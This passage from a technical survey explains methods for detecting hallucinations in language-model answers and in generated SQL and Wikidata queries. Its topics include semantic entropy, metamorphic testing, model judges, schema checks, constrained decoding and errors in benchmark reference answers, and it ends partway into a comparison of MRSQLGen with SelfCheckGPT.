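Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5. Entropy without grouping by meaning reached 0.69. The models, such as Llama 2, were from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

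Grouping answers requires judgement about which differences matter. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The software put these in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the day, and so wrongly treated the model as uncertain. Most people asking the question wouldn't need that distinction, though a historian might.

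For a paragraph, the method first extracts the claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers every question three more times. The questions are needed because a model that writes a biography twice may start with the person's family one time and their profession the next, and this difference doesn't show whether it can give either correctly. Extracting the claims also requires all the earlier decisions about what counts as a claim.

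The main weakness of both sampling methods is consistent error. If the model says 2021 all ten times, perhaps because its training data contained that mistake, the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their method to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This is nearly the reverse of Kim and colleagues' use of the word, for errors that survive every rephrasing. A model that sometimes says 2019 and sometimes 2021 is confabulating according to Farquhar and colleagues, and has a semantic illusion according to Kim and colleagues. (Sinha's "semantic illusion" is different again, and refers to hallucinations that look similar to the source.)

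### Rewording the answer

A model asked the same question several times may repeat the same mistake. One alternative is to reword the question, as Kim and colleagues did to sort errors into types. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) reword the answer instead, using a method called MetaQA, in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*. MetaQA borrows from *metamorphic testing*, in which software testers change an input in a controlled way and check that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should.

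The model first gives a short answer, such as "The US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021". It then writes several sentences with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning, such as "The US regulator did not approve the first Ebola vaccine in 2021". In separate prompts, the model labels each sentence true, false or "not sure". If the original answer is right, the model should label every restatement true and every negation false. Each restatement labelled false or negation labelled true scores 1, and each "not sure" scores 0.5. The average is the hallucination score, and 0.5 or more counts as a hallucination.

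For example, the model might reject four of five restatements, give an uncertain verdict on the fifth and accept three of five negations. The score would be $(4+0.5+3)/10=0.75$.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on 1,582 questions. With GPT-4o, MetaQA's average F1 score was 0.58 and SelfCheckGPT's was 0.40. With the small model Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.44 and 0.21. Part of the gap may come from the temperature setting, because SelfCheckGPT looks for variation between responses and a low temperature makes them less varied. Yang and colleagues ran the models at 0.1, although they also report that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5. Manakul and colleagues had drawn their samples at 1.0.

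MetaQA needs only the model itself, and ten rewordings were about enough. Each rewording requires its own model call, in addition to the calls that write the answer and the rewordings. Even with GPT-4o, MetaQA caught only half of the hallucinations. It can't catch a mistake that the model repeats and confirms in every wording.

### Asking a model to judge

The simplest method is to give a model the question, the answer and any evidence, and ask whether the answer contains a hallucination. This can take just one call to the model. It has also become the usual way to label large test sets, so the results for other detectors often depend on a model's labels.

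How the prompt defines the task can matter more than which model is the judge. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges with two prompts, one asking about faithfulness to the reference answer and the other about factual correctness. Under the second prompt, in effect, a detail did not count as false just because it was missing from the reference. On answers by Mistral 7B, switching from the first prompt to the second raised GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels from a $\kappa$ of 0.02 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, apparently because it already applied the more lenient standard under the first prompt. An even more detailed prompt brought no consistent improvement.

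With the factual prompt, the larger judges' agreement scores were between 0.62 and 0.78, below the 0.81 between the two people. In *CrossHallu* (2026), GPT-4o, given a reference answer, agreed with human labels on 91% of answers ($\kappa$ = 0.82). So a good judge with a short reference answer comes close to a human annotator.

Hallucination is harder to detect when the source documents are long. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a benchmark in which models answer questions from supplied documents of up to 94,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were unfaithful, for an F1 score of 0.69. No other detector they compared did better, including one trained on labelled examples. The judge's F1 score fell from 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and the trained detector's fell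 from 0.73 to 0.50. Newer judges would probably do better, but the comparison did not include any.

They also showed why a model's labels are a poor standard for grading detectors. With a few worked examples in its prompt, the Claude judge scored 0.93 against labels from a model but 0.69 against labels from people. The model's labels apparently came from the same judge without the examples, so the higher score mostly reflects how closely the judge's two sets of answers match, including their shared mistakes. A judge without documents to check against can also repeat the mistakes of the model it is checking, because both may have learned the same falsehood.

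### Which errors detectors flag

Kim and colleagues also tested whether detectors catch the errors that matter most. They re-ran 14 methods from 2021 to 2025, some of which also try to correct errors, on the two small models they had used to sort errors into types. Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating the model's uncertainty. When the models were instructed only to give an answer, these seven methods gave an average hallucination score of 0.61 to expressed uncertainty, 0.54 to confabulations and 0.43 to semantic illusions. Expressed uncertainty should have scored lowest, because Kim and colleagues don't count it as hallucination.

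When the labelling prompts also invited the model to say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, the errors the model still asserted despite that option. They missed 31% of the cases where it expressed uncertainty. However, these confabulations made up only 4% of the failed questions, and the detectors differed widely, so the exact figures may not apply to any particular method.

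The results also call for caution because the detectors saw only the original question, whereas a question can be labelled as expressed uncertainty if the model answers "I don't know" under any variant. A detector that flags a confident wrong answer to such a question is working correctly. The results do show that detectors are better at finding errors on questions where the model sometimes expresses uncertainty than on questions where it never does, which fits the weakness of sampling.

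Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read the model's internal states were best at detecting confabulations, but users of commercial models usually don't have access to these states. Only methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%.

### When people disagree

All these scores depend on human labels, and people agree much more in some tasks than in others. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators had verified answers and supporting evidence, and their agreement ($\kappa$) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators compared an original text with a version that might contain a deliberately added hallucination, and $\kappa$ averaged 0.83. Manakul and colleagues' annotators judged whole sentences from biographies written by GPT-3. Their $\kappa$ was 0.75 on whether a sentence was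 accurate, but only 0.60 when they also had to say whether an error was major or minor.

Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds to label their long documents. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the team collected up to six labels for each sentence. The studies are too different for an exact ranking, but comparing an answer with a known fact is clearly easier than searching a long document for something that may not be there.

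Agreement between annotators does not show which source they should trust. Valjakka and colleagues let their annotators consult outside sources when the reference answer was not enough, but did not record how often the annotators did so. When no source settles a claim, evaluators usually either count it as unsupported, which penalises true but obscure statements, or give it a separate label. A separate label is more honest because it leaves the reader to decide, but it gives no single score for the text.

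Even a published answer key can be incomplete. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a widely used test of common misconceptions, and updated the answers to 238 because they were out of date or left out correct answers. One question asks which cities get more rainfall than Seattle. The original key listed Miami, Boston and a few others as correct, and they added Dallas and Chicago. Rainfall in both added cities is close enough to Seattle's that the right answer may depend on the weather station and years used.

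## Checking that a query is well formed, uses real names and runs

Most checks on text, whether by a trained network or a person, produce an estimate. A program can check several properties of a query exactly, such as whether its brackets match and its columns exist. It usually parses the query first, then looks up the names, checks that the tables, columns and types are compatible, and finally runs the query.

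### One query, five faults

Suppose the shop's database has two tables:

- `Orders`, with the columns `id`, `customer_id`, `date`, `year` and `amount`
- `Customers`, with the columns `id`, `name` and `country`

A user asks, "How much did customers in France spend in 2023?", and a model writes:

```
SELECT SUM(o.total
FROM Orders o
WHERE o.date = 2023
  AND o.customer_id = (
    SELECT c.customer_id
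    FROM Customers c
    WHERE c.country = 'France');
```

The letters `o` and `c` are aliases (short names) for the two tables. The last three lines are a subquery, a query inside the main query, which should find the French customers.

**Parsing.** An SQL parser, which is different from a semantic parser, checks the query against the grammar of SQL. If the query is missing the closing bracket in `SUM(o.total)`, the parser reaches `FROM` with the bracket still open, which no rule allows. The parser also catches syntax borrowed from another database system, as long as it uses the grammar of the system the query is written for. It doesn't check the schema, so a made-up column passes.

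The next program compares every table and column name in the query with the schema. It finds no column called `total` in either table. Because a schema lists every column, this proves that the name does not exist. The proof holds only if the program's copy of the schema is current, since a month-old copy would make it reject a column added yesterday. The check also does not show what the model should have written. Here `amount` is the obvious replacement, but some missing names have no obvious one.

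Each column has to be matched to its table. The column `customer_id` exists only in `Orders`. In `Customers` the same number is called `id`, so `c.customer_id` has to become `c.id`. A program that only checked names against a single list of all columns would miss this error.

The alias makes the fault visible. If the model had written `customer_id` without the alias, the name would have referred to the outer query's column. With the other faults fixed, the query would run and add up every customer's orders for 2023, provided the shop had at least one customer in France.

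**Checking types.** The condition `o.date = 2023` compares a date with a number. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, rejects it, but SQLite, which the Spider and BIRD benchmarks use, runs it and finds no matching orders. The corrected condition is `o.year = 2023`.

**Running the query.** The equals sign before the subquery expects a single value. If the shop has one French customer, the query runs and is correct. If it has two, most systems stop with an error, though SQLite silently uses the first. This fault depends on the data, so no inspection of the query and the schema can settle it. Replacing `=` with `IN` repairs it:

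```
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM Orders o
WHERE o.year = 2023
  AND o.customer_id IN (
    SELECT c.id
    FROM Customers c
    WHERE c.country = 'France');
```

A database engine makes all of these checks itself when it receives a query, but it usually stops at the first error. A separate check can list every invalid name at once, which is more useful to a model that has to correct the query.

### An automatic check for Oracle databases

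*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, published in July 2026, describes a system that does these lookups for Oracle databases. Its developers, who are not from Oracle, distinguish four classes of error:

| Class | Example | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom identifier | `FROM ORDERS_SUMMARY`, when no such table exists | Name lookup |
| Column assigned to the wrong table | `SELECT c_name FROM LINEITEM`, when `c_name` belongs to `CUSTOMER` | Matching columns to tables |
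| Wrong SQL dialect | `TOP n`, from SQL Server, where Oracle needs `FETCH FIRST n ROWS ONLY` | Parsing with Oracle's grammar, or running |
| Wrong logic | A missing condition or the wrong grouping | None of these, if the query runs |

Phantom identifiers caused most of the failures in the test without a schema. The developers examined 50 failures and also found seven columns assigned to the wrong table and two dialect errors. They found no logic errors, but they sampled only queries that had failed to run, and most logic errors don't stop a query from running.

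When SAL starts, it copies all table and column names from Oracle's own catalogue. For each question it selects the tables that seem relevant and puts their columns in the prompt. After the model has written a query, SAL looks up every column reference that has an alias and calculates a "hallucination index":

$$\mathrm{Hidx}=\frac{\text{column references that do not exist}}{\text{all column references}}$$

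With its bracket repaired, the shop query above has five such references. Two of them, `o.total` and `c.customer_id`, do not exist, so the index is 0.4. If a name only lacks its usual prefix, as in `O.ORDERDATE` for `O.O_ORDERDATE`, SAL corrects it without calling the model. Otherwise, it sends the model the bad references and the valid columns and requests a new query, at most twice. The check takes less than a millisecond. It skips columns without an alias, so it would miss the plain `customer_id`.

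The developers tested SAL with GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions about a standard sales database with eight tables:

| What the model received | Queries that ran | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 12 | 11 |
| The question and a hand-written schema description | 475 | 310 |
| SAL's prompt, followed by its check | 487 | 313 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from showing the model the schema. SAL and the hand-written description scored almost the same. Of SAL's 313 correct queries, 276 were right at the first attempt, 22 after an automatic correction and 15 after the model tried again. The check added 37 correct queries, and without them SAL would have done worse than the hand-written description. SAL's selection of tables may have lost about as many correct queries as the check added. The test also favours SAL somewhat, because the same team wrote the questions and the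 keyword lists that select the tables.

Only 13 of SAL's 187 failures were queries that didn't run. The other 174 ran but returned the wrong result. A further attempt, prompted by the mismatch with the reference result, corrected none of them.

The added delay is less clear. The developers report a median of 18 milliseconds and a mean of 2.2 seconds, and they attribute the higher mean to a minority of complex queries that needed another attempt. They also report that half of the complex questions, which made up 60% of the test, took over 8.2 seconds, but that only 5% of all questions took longer than 6.3 seconds. These last two figures cannot both be true of the same 500 questions. The delay was measured against running a ready-made query, so it includes the time the model takes to write the query, which makes a median of 18 milliseconds even harder to believe. Users will probably wait seconds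 for an answer to a complicated question.

### Identifiers made of digits

Running a query is a weaker check in Wikidata than in SQL, because a pattern with a made-up property matches nothing instead of raising an error. Looking up the identifier still shows whether it exists.

Models easily invent Wikidata identifiers because the digits are arbitrary, whereas they can often guess a column name such as `population` from its meaning. The full list of identifiers is also too long to fit in a prompt. In *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) count over 100 million entities in Wikidata and about 3,000 properties useful for answering questions.

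Their remedy was to let the model write names and have software turn the names into identifiers afterwards. For the question "What car models does GM make?", the two versions of the pattern come down to:

```
# with identifiers
?model wdt:P176 wd:Q81965 .
?model wdt:P31/wdt:P279* wd:Q3231690 .

# with names
?model wdt:manufacturer wd:Q81965 .
?model wdt:instance_of/wdt:subclass_of* wd:automobile_model .
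```

Both queries ask for automobile models, including instances of its subclasses, whose manufacturer is General Motors. The conversion works because property and class names are unique in Wikidata. Other entities can share a name ("Lincoln" may be a president, a car brand or a sparrow), so a separate program identified General Motors in the question and supplied its number.

Xu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each format. It answered 75.6% of the development questions correctly with names and 73.6% with identifiers. Even with readable names, the model used the wrong property in 17% of its 111 failures. When asked what Martin Luther King did in his life, for example, it looked up his occupation, while the reference query used the movement he belonged to.

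Sharma and colleagues went further in February 2025 with a method called PGMR, in which the model writes no identifiers. It writes a query with placeholders, each with a label and a short description, such as "Albert Einstein, German-born theoretical physicist". Software then searches a stored list for the identifier with the same label. If it finds none, or several, it compares embeddings of the label and description and takes the closest match.

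Across three models and three test sets, 75% of the queries contained at least one invented identifier when the model wrote them directly. Looking up likely identifiers beforehand and putting them in the prompt reduced this to 9%. PGMR reduced it to almost zero, as expected, because every identifier comes from the list. The lookup takes less than two milliseconds per identifier.

An identifier from the list can still be the wrong one. On QALD-10, the hardest of the test sets, the entities in PGMR's queries matched those in the reference for 42% to 65% of questions, depending on the model. Looking up the entities beforehand raised the match rate for all three models, to between 46% and 75%, although some queries still contained invented identifiers. PGMR still produced slightly more queries that matched the reference as a whole.

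A search for the closest match returns something even when the right entity is missing. Sharma and colleagues tested this by deleting entities from the list and making the system decline whenever the best match scored below a threshold. Raising the threshold led to more correct refusals but fewer correct queries for answerable questions, and about 0.85 was the best compromise. With a threshold, the check is an estimate again. The experiment deleted only entities, so it does not show whether the system would decline a question that needs a missing property, such as crime rate.

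### Blocking wrong tokens in advance

*Constrained decoding* prevents bad names while the model is still writing. Before each token, software works out which tokens could continue a valid query and sets the probability of all others to zero. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens after $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$\Pr{}_A(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{\Pr(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v\in A}\Pr(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

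where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens so far. The division makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

In the shop query, the model could not have written `o.total`, because no column name begins with `total`. It is harder to restrict the model to columns from the right table, because `SELECT` comes before `FROM` in SQL. When the model writes `o.`, the query has not yet defined which table `o` refers to, so the software has to allow columns from several tables and check later that the chosen column belongs to `o`.

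*PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) was an early method for checking SQL as a model generates it. The model keeps several partial queries going at once, and an SQL parser discards those that can no longer become valid. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) gives two examples of errors that PICARD rejects: `count ()`, which breaks the grammar, and a table called `vocal` that the database does not have. According to *Semantic Parsing for Complex Data Retrieval* (2023), PICARD eliminates invalid SQL almost entirely.

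*TIARA* (Shu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) stores a knowledge base's valid names in a prefix tree, where each branch is a token and each full path spells out a name. When the model writes a name, it can only choose tokens that continue a path in the tree.

A constraint can also block correct queries. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026), in *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*, tested small Qwen2.5 models on Spider with a grammar that included the tables and columns. The grammar raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.6% to 35.1% but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 64.3% to 60.0%. In the larger model, it corrected 28 queries but made 73 correct ones wrong.

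Their grammar caused the problem because it had no rule for `IS NOT NULL`, outer joins or a list of values after `IN`. A better model writes more correct queries without a constraint, so an incomplete grammar is more likely to make its output worse. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that, after corrections to an existing SQL grammar, the constraint improved every model tested on the same 1,034 Spider questions.

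### When the right name does not exist

The more serious objection is that when the ontology lacks the property a question needs, restricting the parser to real names can hide its error. A parser asked for France's crime rate might invent a property, which a lookup would catch. If a constraint blocks that property, the parser has to use a real one, perhaps the unemployment rate, and the wrong query passes every check described so far.

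In *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022) deleted parts of Freebase, an older knowledge base, so that a third of their questions had no answer, and then tested three parsers. RnG-KBQA, which did not use constrained decoding, replaced a deleted relation about cricket tournaments with an imaginary one called `championship`. ReTraCk and TIARA, which did use it, replaced deleted relations with real ones. For example, when asked which power plug standard can handle more than 50 hertz, ReTraCk used the relation for rated voltage because the relation for frequency had been deleted.

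Patidar and colleagues do not count these substitutions, but they report how often each parser correctly declined to write a query when a relation was missing:

| Parser | Constrained decoding | Trained on answerable questions only | Also trained on unanswerable ones | The same, with score thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | no | 0% | 67% | 86% |
| ReTraCk | yes | 19% | 74% | 76% |
| TIARA | yes | 0% | 41% | 77% |

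The parsers differ in too many other ways for the table to isolate the effect of the constraint, but it does show that a constrained parser can learn to decline. TIARA improved a lot with thresholds because its wrong substitutes usually had low scores. The thresholds also reduced its share of correct queries for answerable questions from 78% to 74%.

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) measures the effect of the constraint more directly, in software agents that choose a tool. Lee gave small Qwen3 models a request and ten tools, and told them to answer "None" if no tool fitted. The models could write freely in one condition, and only one of the ten names or "None" in the other. The restriction helped when a tool fitted, but when none did, it lowered the share of correct refusals by up to 29.5 percentage points, even though "None" was still allowed.

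Part of this change came from limiting the answer to one line. When both conditions had that limit, restricting the names lowered the smallest model's correct refusals from 59% to 35.5% in English but raised them from 44% to 63.5% in Korean. Across all the models, most of the refusals that the restriction added replaced output that contained no readable answer. Constraints can therefore severely discourage refusal, but they do not always discourage it.

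Neither experiment compares the same parser with and without the constraint on questions with an ontology gap, so we can only infer how many visible errors the constraint would turn into hidden ones. The number could be large, since over half of the ontology-gap queries from Bacciu and colleagues' unconstrained parser did not run, and a constraint would make many of those runnable. SAL's repairs carry a similar risk, because a model that receives a list of valid columns after inventing one is likely to pick from the list.

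*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a constrained decoder that hides columns a user may not see and refuses when no allowed column is left. This refusal rule would rarely help with an ontology gap, because some real column is nearly always available.

The share of probability that the constraint removes may be a better signal. If a model gives most of its probability to `crime_rate` and the software blocks that name, the software could report this instead of moving on to the next most likely name. Lee measured this share at the first token of the answer. Below about 48%, it did not predict the harm from the constraint, but above that it predicted the harm strongly. Nobody has shown that the same threshold works for queries. A simpler precaution is to let the model write the query without the constraint first, look up the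 names it used, and treat any that do not exist as possible gaps in the ontology before trying to repair them.

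## Checking that a query means what the user asked

A query that returns France's population when the user asked for its crime rate passes every check in the previous section, because its grammar is correct, its names exist and it runs. Catching the mistake requires checking the query against the question. In a benchmark, software can do this by comparing the query with a reference query, but elsewhere there is usually no reference, since users rely on the parser to write the query for them.

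### Four standards of agreement

Let $\hat{Q}$ be the generated query, $Q$ the reference, and $Q(D)$ the result of running $Q$ on database $D$. There are four common standards for saying that the two agree:

- *Exact match*: $\hat{Q}$ and $Q$ are the same text.
- *Equivalence*: $\hat{Q}(D)=Q(D)$ for every database $D$ that the schema allows.
- *Test-suite accuracy*: $\hat{Q}(D_i)=Q(D_i)$ for each of several test databases $D_1,\dots,D_k$.
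- *Execution accuracy*: $\hat{Q}(D)=Q(D)$ for one test database $D$.

The standards are listed from strictest to most lenient, so a query that meets one also meets those below it, provided the single test database belongs to the suite. Exact match rejects some correct queries, such as one that lists the same conditions in a different order. Some benchmarks compare clause by clause to avoid this, but they would still reject an equivalent date range where the reference has `year = 2023`. Execution accuracy can accept a wrong query that happens to return the right result.

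Suppose someone asks the shop, "How many customers ordered something in 2023?"

```
-- reference
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;

-- generated
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
```

`DISTINCT` makes the reference count each customer once, while the generated query counts orders. Whether anyone notices depends on the data:

| Test database | Orders in 2023 | Reference | Generated |
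|---|---|---|---|
| A | One each from Alice, Bob and Chen | 3 | 3 |
| B | The same, and a second one from Alice | 3 | 4 |

On database A the wrong query counts as correct. A test suite containing both databases would reject it.

Such luck seems to be fairly rare. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting*, inspected 100 queries that differed from their Spider references but returned the same results, and judged 98 of them correct. It may be more common in BIRD. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had to add data for 6 of 100 BIRD questions to stop wrong queries from passing. One question was about the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so a query that sorts them character by character can rank an eleven-minute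 lap as faster than a two-minute one. The original data did not expose this mistake, so Jin and colleagues added a lap of just over eleven minutes.

A test suite does the same thing systematically. Software makes small changes to the reference query, such as dropping `DISTINCT` or replacing `>` with `>=`, and generates random databases until the altered queries return different results from the original. A generated query with one of these faults will then fail on at least one database, but a query with a different fault may still pass.

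### Why no program can decide equivalence

Only equivalence fully rules out a lucky match between two queries' results, and no program can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries. To see why, take any computer program $P$. A table can record a run of $P$, with rows for the contents of its memory at each step. One can write an SQL query that returns a row only if the table contains a complete and correct record of $P$ running from start to finish. The query checks that the first step is right, that each later step follows from the one before, and that the last step is a halt.

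Now compare this query with one that never returns anything. If $P$ eventually halts, some database contains the record of its run, and the two queries differ on that database. If $P$ never halts, no such record exists and the queries are equivalent. A program that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. (The argument assumes that tables can be as large as necessary.)

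The proof rules out a checker that works for all queries, but a checker can still work for many. For queries that only join tables, filter by equality and select columns, algorithms can always correctly decide whether two queries are equivalent. For a wider range of queries, *SQLGovernor* (2025) describes provers that translate both queries into algebra and try to prove the resulting expressions equal. It describes these provers as highly reliable but says they require a lot of computation. If such a prover finds no proof, the queries may still be equivalent.

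Other tools look for a counterexample, a small database on which the two queries return different results, such as database B above. If a tool searches all databases with up to three rows per table and finds no difference, any counterexample must be larger. This is good evidence against most everyday mistakes, but a query with `LIMIT 10` in place of `LIMIT 20` would pass.

A prover also needs the rules that the data follow. The condition `year = 2023` and a `date` range covering 2023 select the same orders only if `year` always matches the year in `date`. Given only the column names and types, a prover must classify the two queries as different, because the schema allows an order dated 2023 to have a `year` of 2022.

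### Errors in the references

Even a proof of equivalence shows only that the query means the same as the reference, and many references are wrong. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, used GPT-4o to look for wrong references in the development sets of BIRD and Spider, the parts of these benchmarks whose answers are public. They checked its findings by hand and confirmed 106 errors in BIRD (6.9% of the questions) and 16 in Spider (1.5%). One Spider question asks which countries have a greater surface area than any country in Europe. The reference returns every country larger than the smallest in Europe, but the question almost certainly means larger than the largest.

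Jin and colleagues searched more thoroughly and found far more errors. They built an agent on OpenAI's o3 model that tests each reference by running its own queries on the database. SQL experts then reviewed everything it flagged, looked for the same mistakes elsewhere and added errors known from an earlier human audit. In BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, 263 of the 498 distinct questions (52.8%) had annotation errors. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider, 76 of the 121 questions with public references (62.8%) had errors. These were the references as of August 2025, and the Spider team updated them that October.

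Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four overlapping groups:

| Problem | Share of faulty BIRD questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator misunderstood the data or schema | 58% | The reference counts people who edited a post as its owners |
| The question is ambiguous | 30% | Two tables have a column for the diagnosis |
| The query does not match the question's wording | 29% | The reference includes boundary values that the question excludes |
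| The domain knowledge is wrong | 11% | Enrolment for grades 1 to 12 includes kindergarten |

Their random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's full development set is a better guide to the share of wrong reference queries than the 52.8%, which also counts ambiguous questions whose references may be correct. They corrected 48 of the 100 questions in some way and changed the reference query in 41.

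They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the 100 questions, before and after the corrections. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. With only 16 systems, a correlation that weak could arise by chance. The order on the uncorrected sample correlated at 0.85 with the order on the full development set, so the sample was not unusual. The new ranking is not very reliable either, since each question is worth one percentage point.

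For 12 questions, correcting only the reference query changed the grade of CHESS's answer from wrong to right. In five of them, the annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a count. This is the same mistake as in the shop example, but here it was in the reference query, and CHESS's query was correct.

### A parser with missing symbols

Detecting ontology gaps requires a method that works without a reference query. To test several such methods, Bacciu and colleagues withheld 110 of KQA Pro's symbols from their parser's training, among them "employer", "head of state" and "number of speakers". They used 58 of these to train a hallucination detector, 10 to tune it and 42 to test it, so the detector could not succeed by memorising which symbols were missing.

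The detector is a small neural network that decides whether to deliver or withhold each query. Its input can include three signals from the parser. The first is a confidence score, calculated from the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that the parser gave to the $n$ tokens of its query:

$$\mathrm{CS}=\sqrt[n]{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n}$$

Taking the $n$th root keeps long queries from scoring low merely because they are long. The second signal, called *Monte Carlo dropout*, is how much the confidence score varies over 30 runs of the parser, each with some of its neurons switched off at random. The third signal is the *activations*, the values computed inside the part of the network that processes the question.

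The test set had 19,679 questions that the parser had the symbols for and 1,467 that needed a withheld symbol. On 46.27% of the latter, about 679, the parser still wrote a query that ran. Bacciu and colleagues scored the detection of these queries by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the hallucinated and the correct queries. They did the same for ordinary errors, where the parser had every symbol it needed, and for unrelated commands such as "Turn on the lights!":

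| Method | Ontology gaps | Ordinary errors | Unrelated commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject symbol in the parser | 0.490 | 0.471 | 0.466 |
| Confidence below a threshold | 0.480 | 0.653 | 0.456 |
| Detector with activations | 0.498 | 0.474 | 0.466 |
| Detector with confidence | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.552 |
| Detector with both | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.703 |
| Detector with all three signals | 0.659 | 0.660 | 0.618 |

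A detector that never flagged a query would also score 0.49. About 96% of the queries in the ontology-gap test were correct, so approving everything gives an F1 of 0.98 for the correct queries and 0 for the hallucinated ones, which average 0.49. The reject symbol did no better, catching no new gaps in preliminary tests. Bacciu and colleagues had trained the parser to produce it for questions that needed a withheld symbol, but the parser memorised those questions.

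The best detector's score of 0.701 is an improvement, but it may make the detector look more accurate than it is. Together with the average precision and recall that Bacciu and colleagues report, the score implies that the detector caught a little under half of the 679 hallucinated queries and that about six in ten of its alarms were false. It wrongly withheld only about 3% of the correct queries, but there were so many correct queries that these false alarms outnumbered the hallucinations it caught.

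Activations helped only when combined with confidence. Confidence worked much better as an input to the network than with a simple threshold. If the network received only that one number, the gain must come mostly from a better cutoff, so confidence may still contain information about gaps despite the threshold's poor score.

With the detector, 97% of delivered queries returned the right answer, up from 93%, while the simple threshold reached 96%. Bacciu and colleagues tested only one dataset and one small parser, and they simulated the gaps.

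### Rewording the question

Unlike Bacciu and colleagues' detector, which needs access to the parser's internals, metamorphic testing needs only the parser's output. For text, MetaQA rewords the answer and asks the model whether each version is true. For queries, the usual approach is to reword the question, run the query the parser generates from it, and compare the result with that of the original query.

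*Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SQLHD. In the first stage, the model only lists the tables and columns the question needs. SQLHD changes the question or the schema in one of eight ways and checks whether the list changes as it should. For example, replacing "older than" with "younger than" should not affect the list, because both need the age column. If the list passes, the model writes the SQL, and SQLHD tests it with nine more kinds of change, to things like superlatives, ranges or the whole database.

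One of the first eight relations replaces an entity with an unrelated one and treats any change in the list as a hallucination. That makes sense for replacing France with Germany, but replacing "customers" with "suppliers" would raise a false alarm if the two have separate tables.

SQLHD's F1 scores ranged from 69% to 83%, higher than those of models judging their own queries. One of the paper's listed contributions is about finding errors in spreadsheets, which looks like a leftover from another paper, so the details warrant some caution.

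MRSQLGen, the system that Lin, Zhu and colleagues published in July 2026, targets what they call *intent-violating hallucinations*, queries that run but do not match what the user meant. These made up 78% of the 3,968 wrong queries that they examined to design it. Their main example is a request for the names of all customers who placed orders in 2024. The database stores full dates such as `2024-01-15`, but the model's query selects the orders with this condition:

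```
WHERE O.order_date = '2024'
```

No date equals `'2024'`, so the result is empty. MRSQLGen has the model answer several altered questions and checks each result against the original one:

| Altered question | Its result | Expected relation to the original result | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in May 2024 | Bob, Charlie | Subset | No |
| Orders from 2023 to 2024 | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana | Superset | Yes |
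| Orders in 2024, with instructions to think step by step | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana | Equal | No |

In the first row, Bob and Charlie should have been in the original result, because anyone who ordered in May 2024 also ordered in 2024. That rule holds whatever the database contains, so MRSQLGen can apply it without a reference. The second relation can't reveal the error here, because every list of names is a superset of an empty one.

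A failed relation does not show which of the two queries is wrong, so MRSQLGen takes a vote. With $n$ altered questions, it flags the original query if

$$\frac{\text{number of relations that fail}}{n}>\rho$$

Lin, Zhu and colleagues found that $\rho=0.8$ worked best. At that setting, the three questions in the table would not be enough, since only two of the three relations fail. The system chooses from 26 rewriting rules by looking up similar questions and queries in a collection of past mistakes. When the researchers replaced these tailored rewrites with ten ordinary paraphrases, the F1 score for GPT-4o's queries on BIRD fell from 0.69 to 0.57.

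### Why repeated sampling misses wrong queries

Lin, Zhu and colleagues compared MRSQLGen with SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement among repeated answers, and with models acting as judges. These are the results on BIRD for queries by GPT-4o and by CodeLlama, an older open model with 13 billion parameters:

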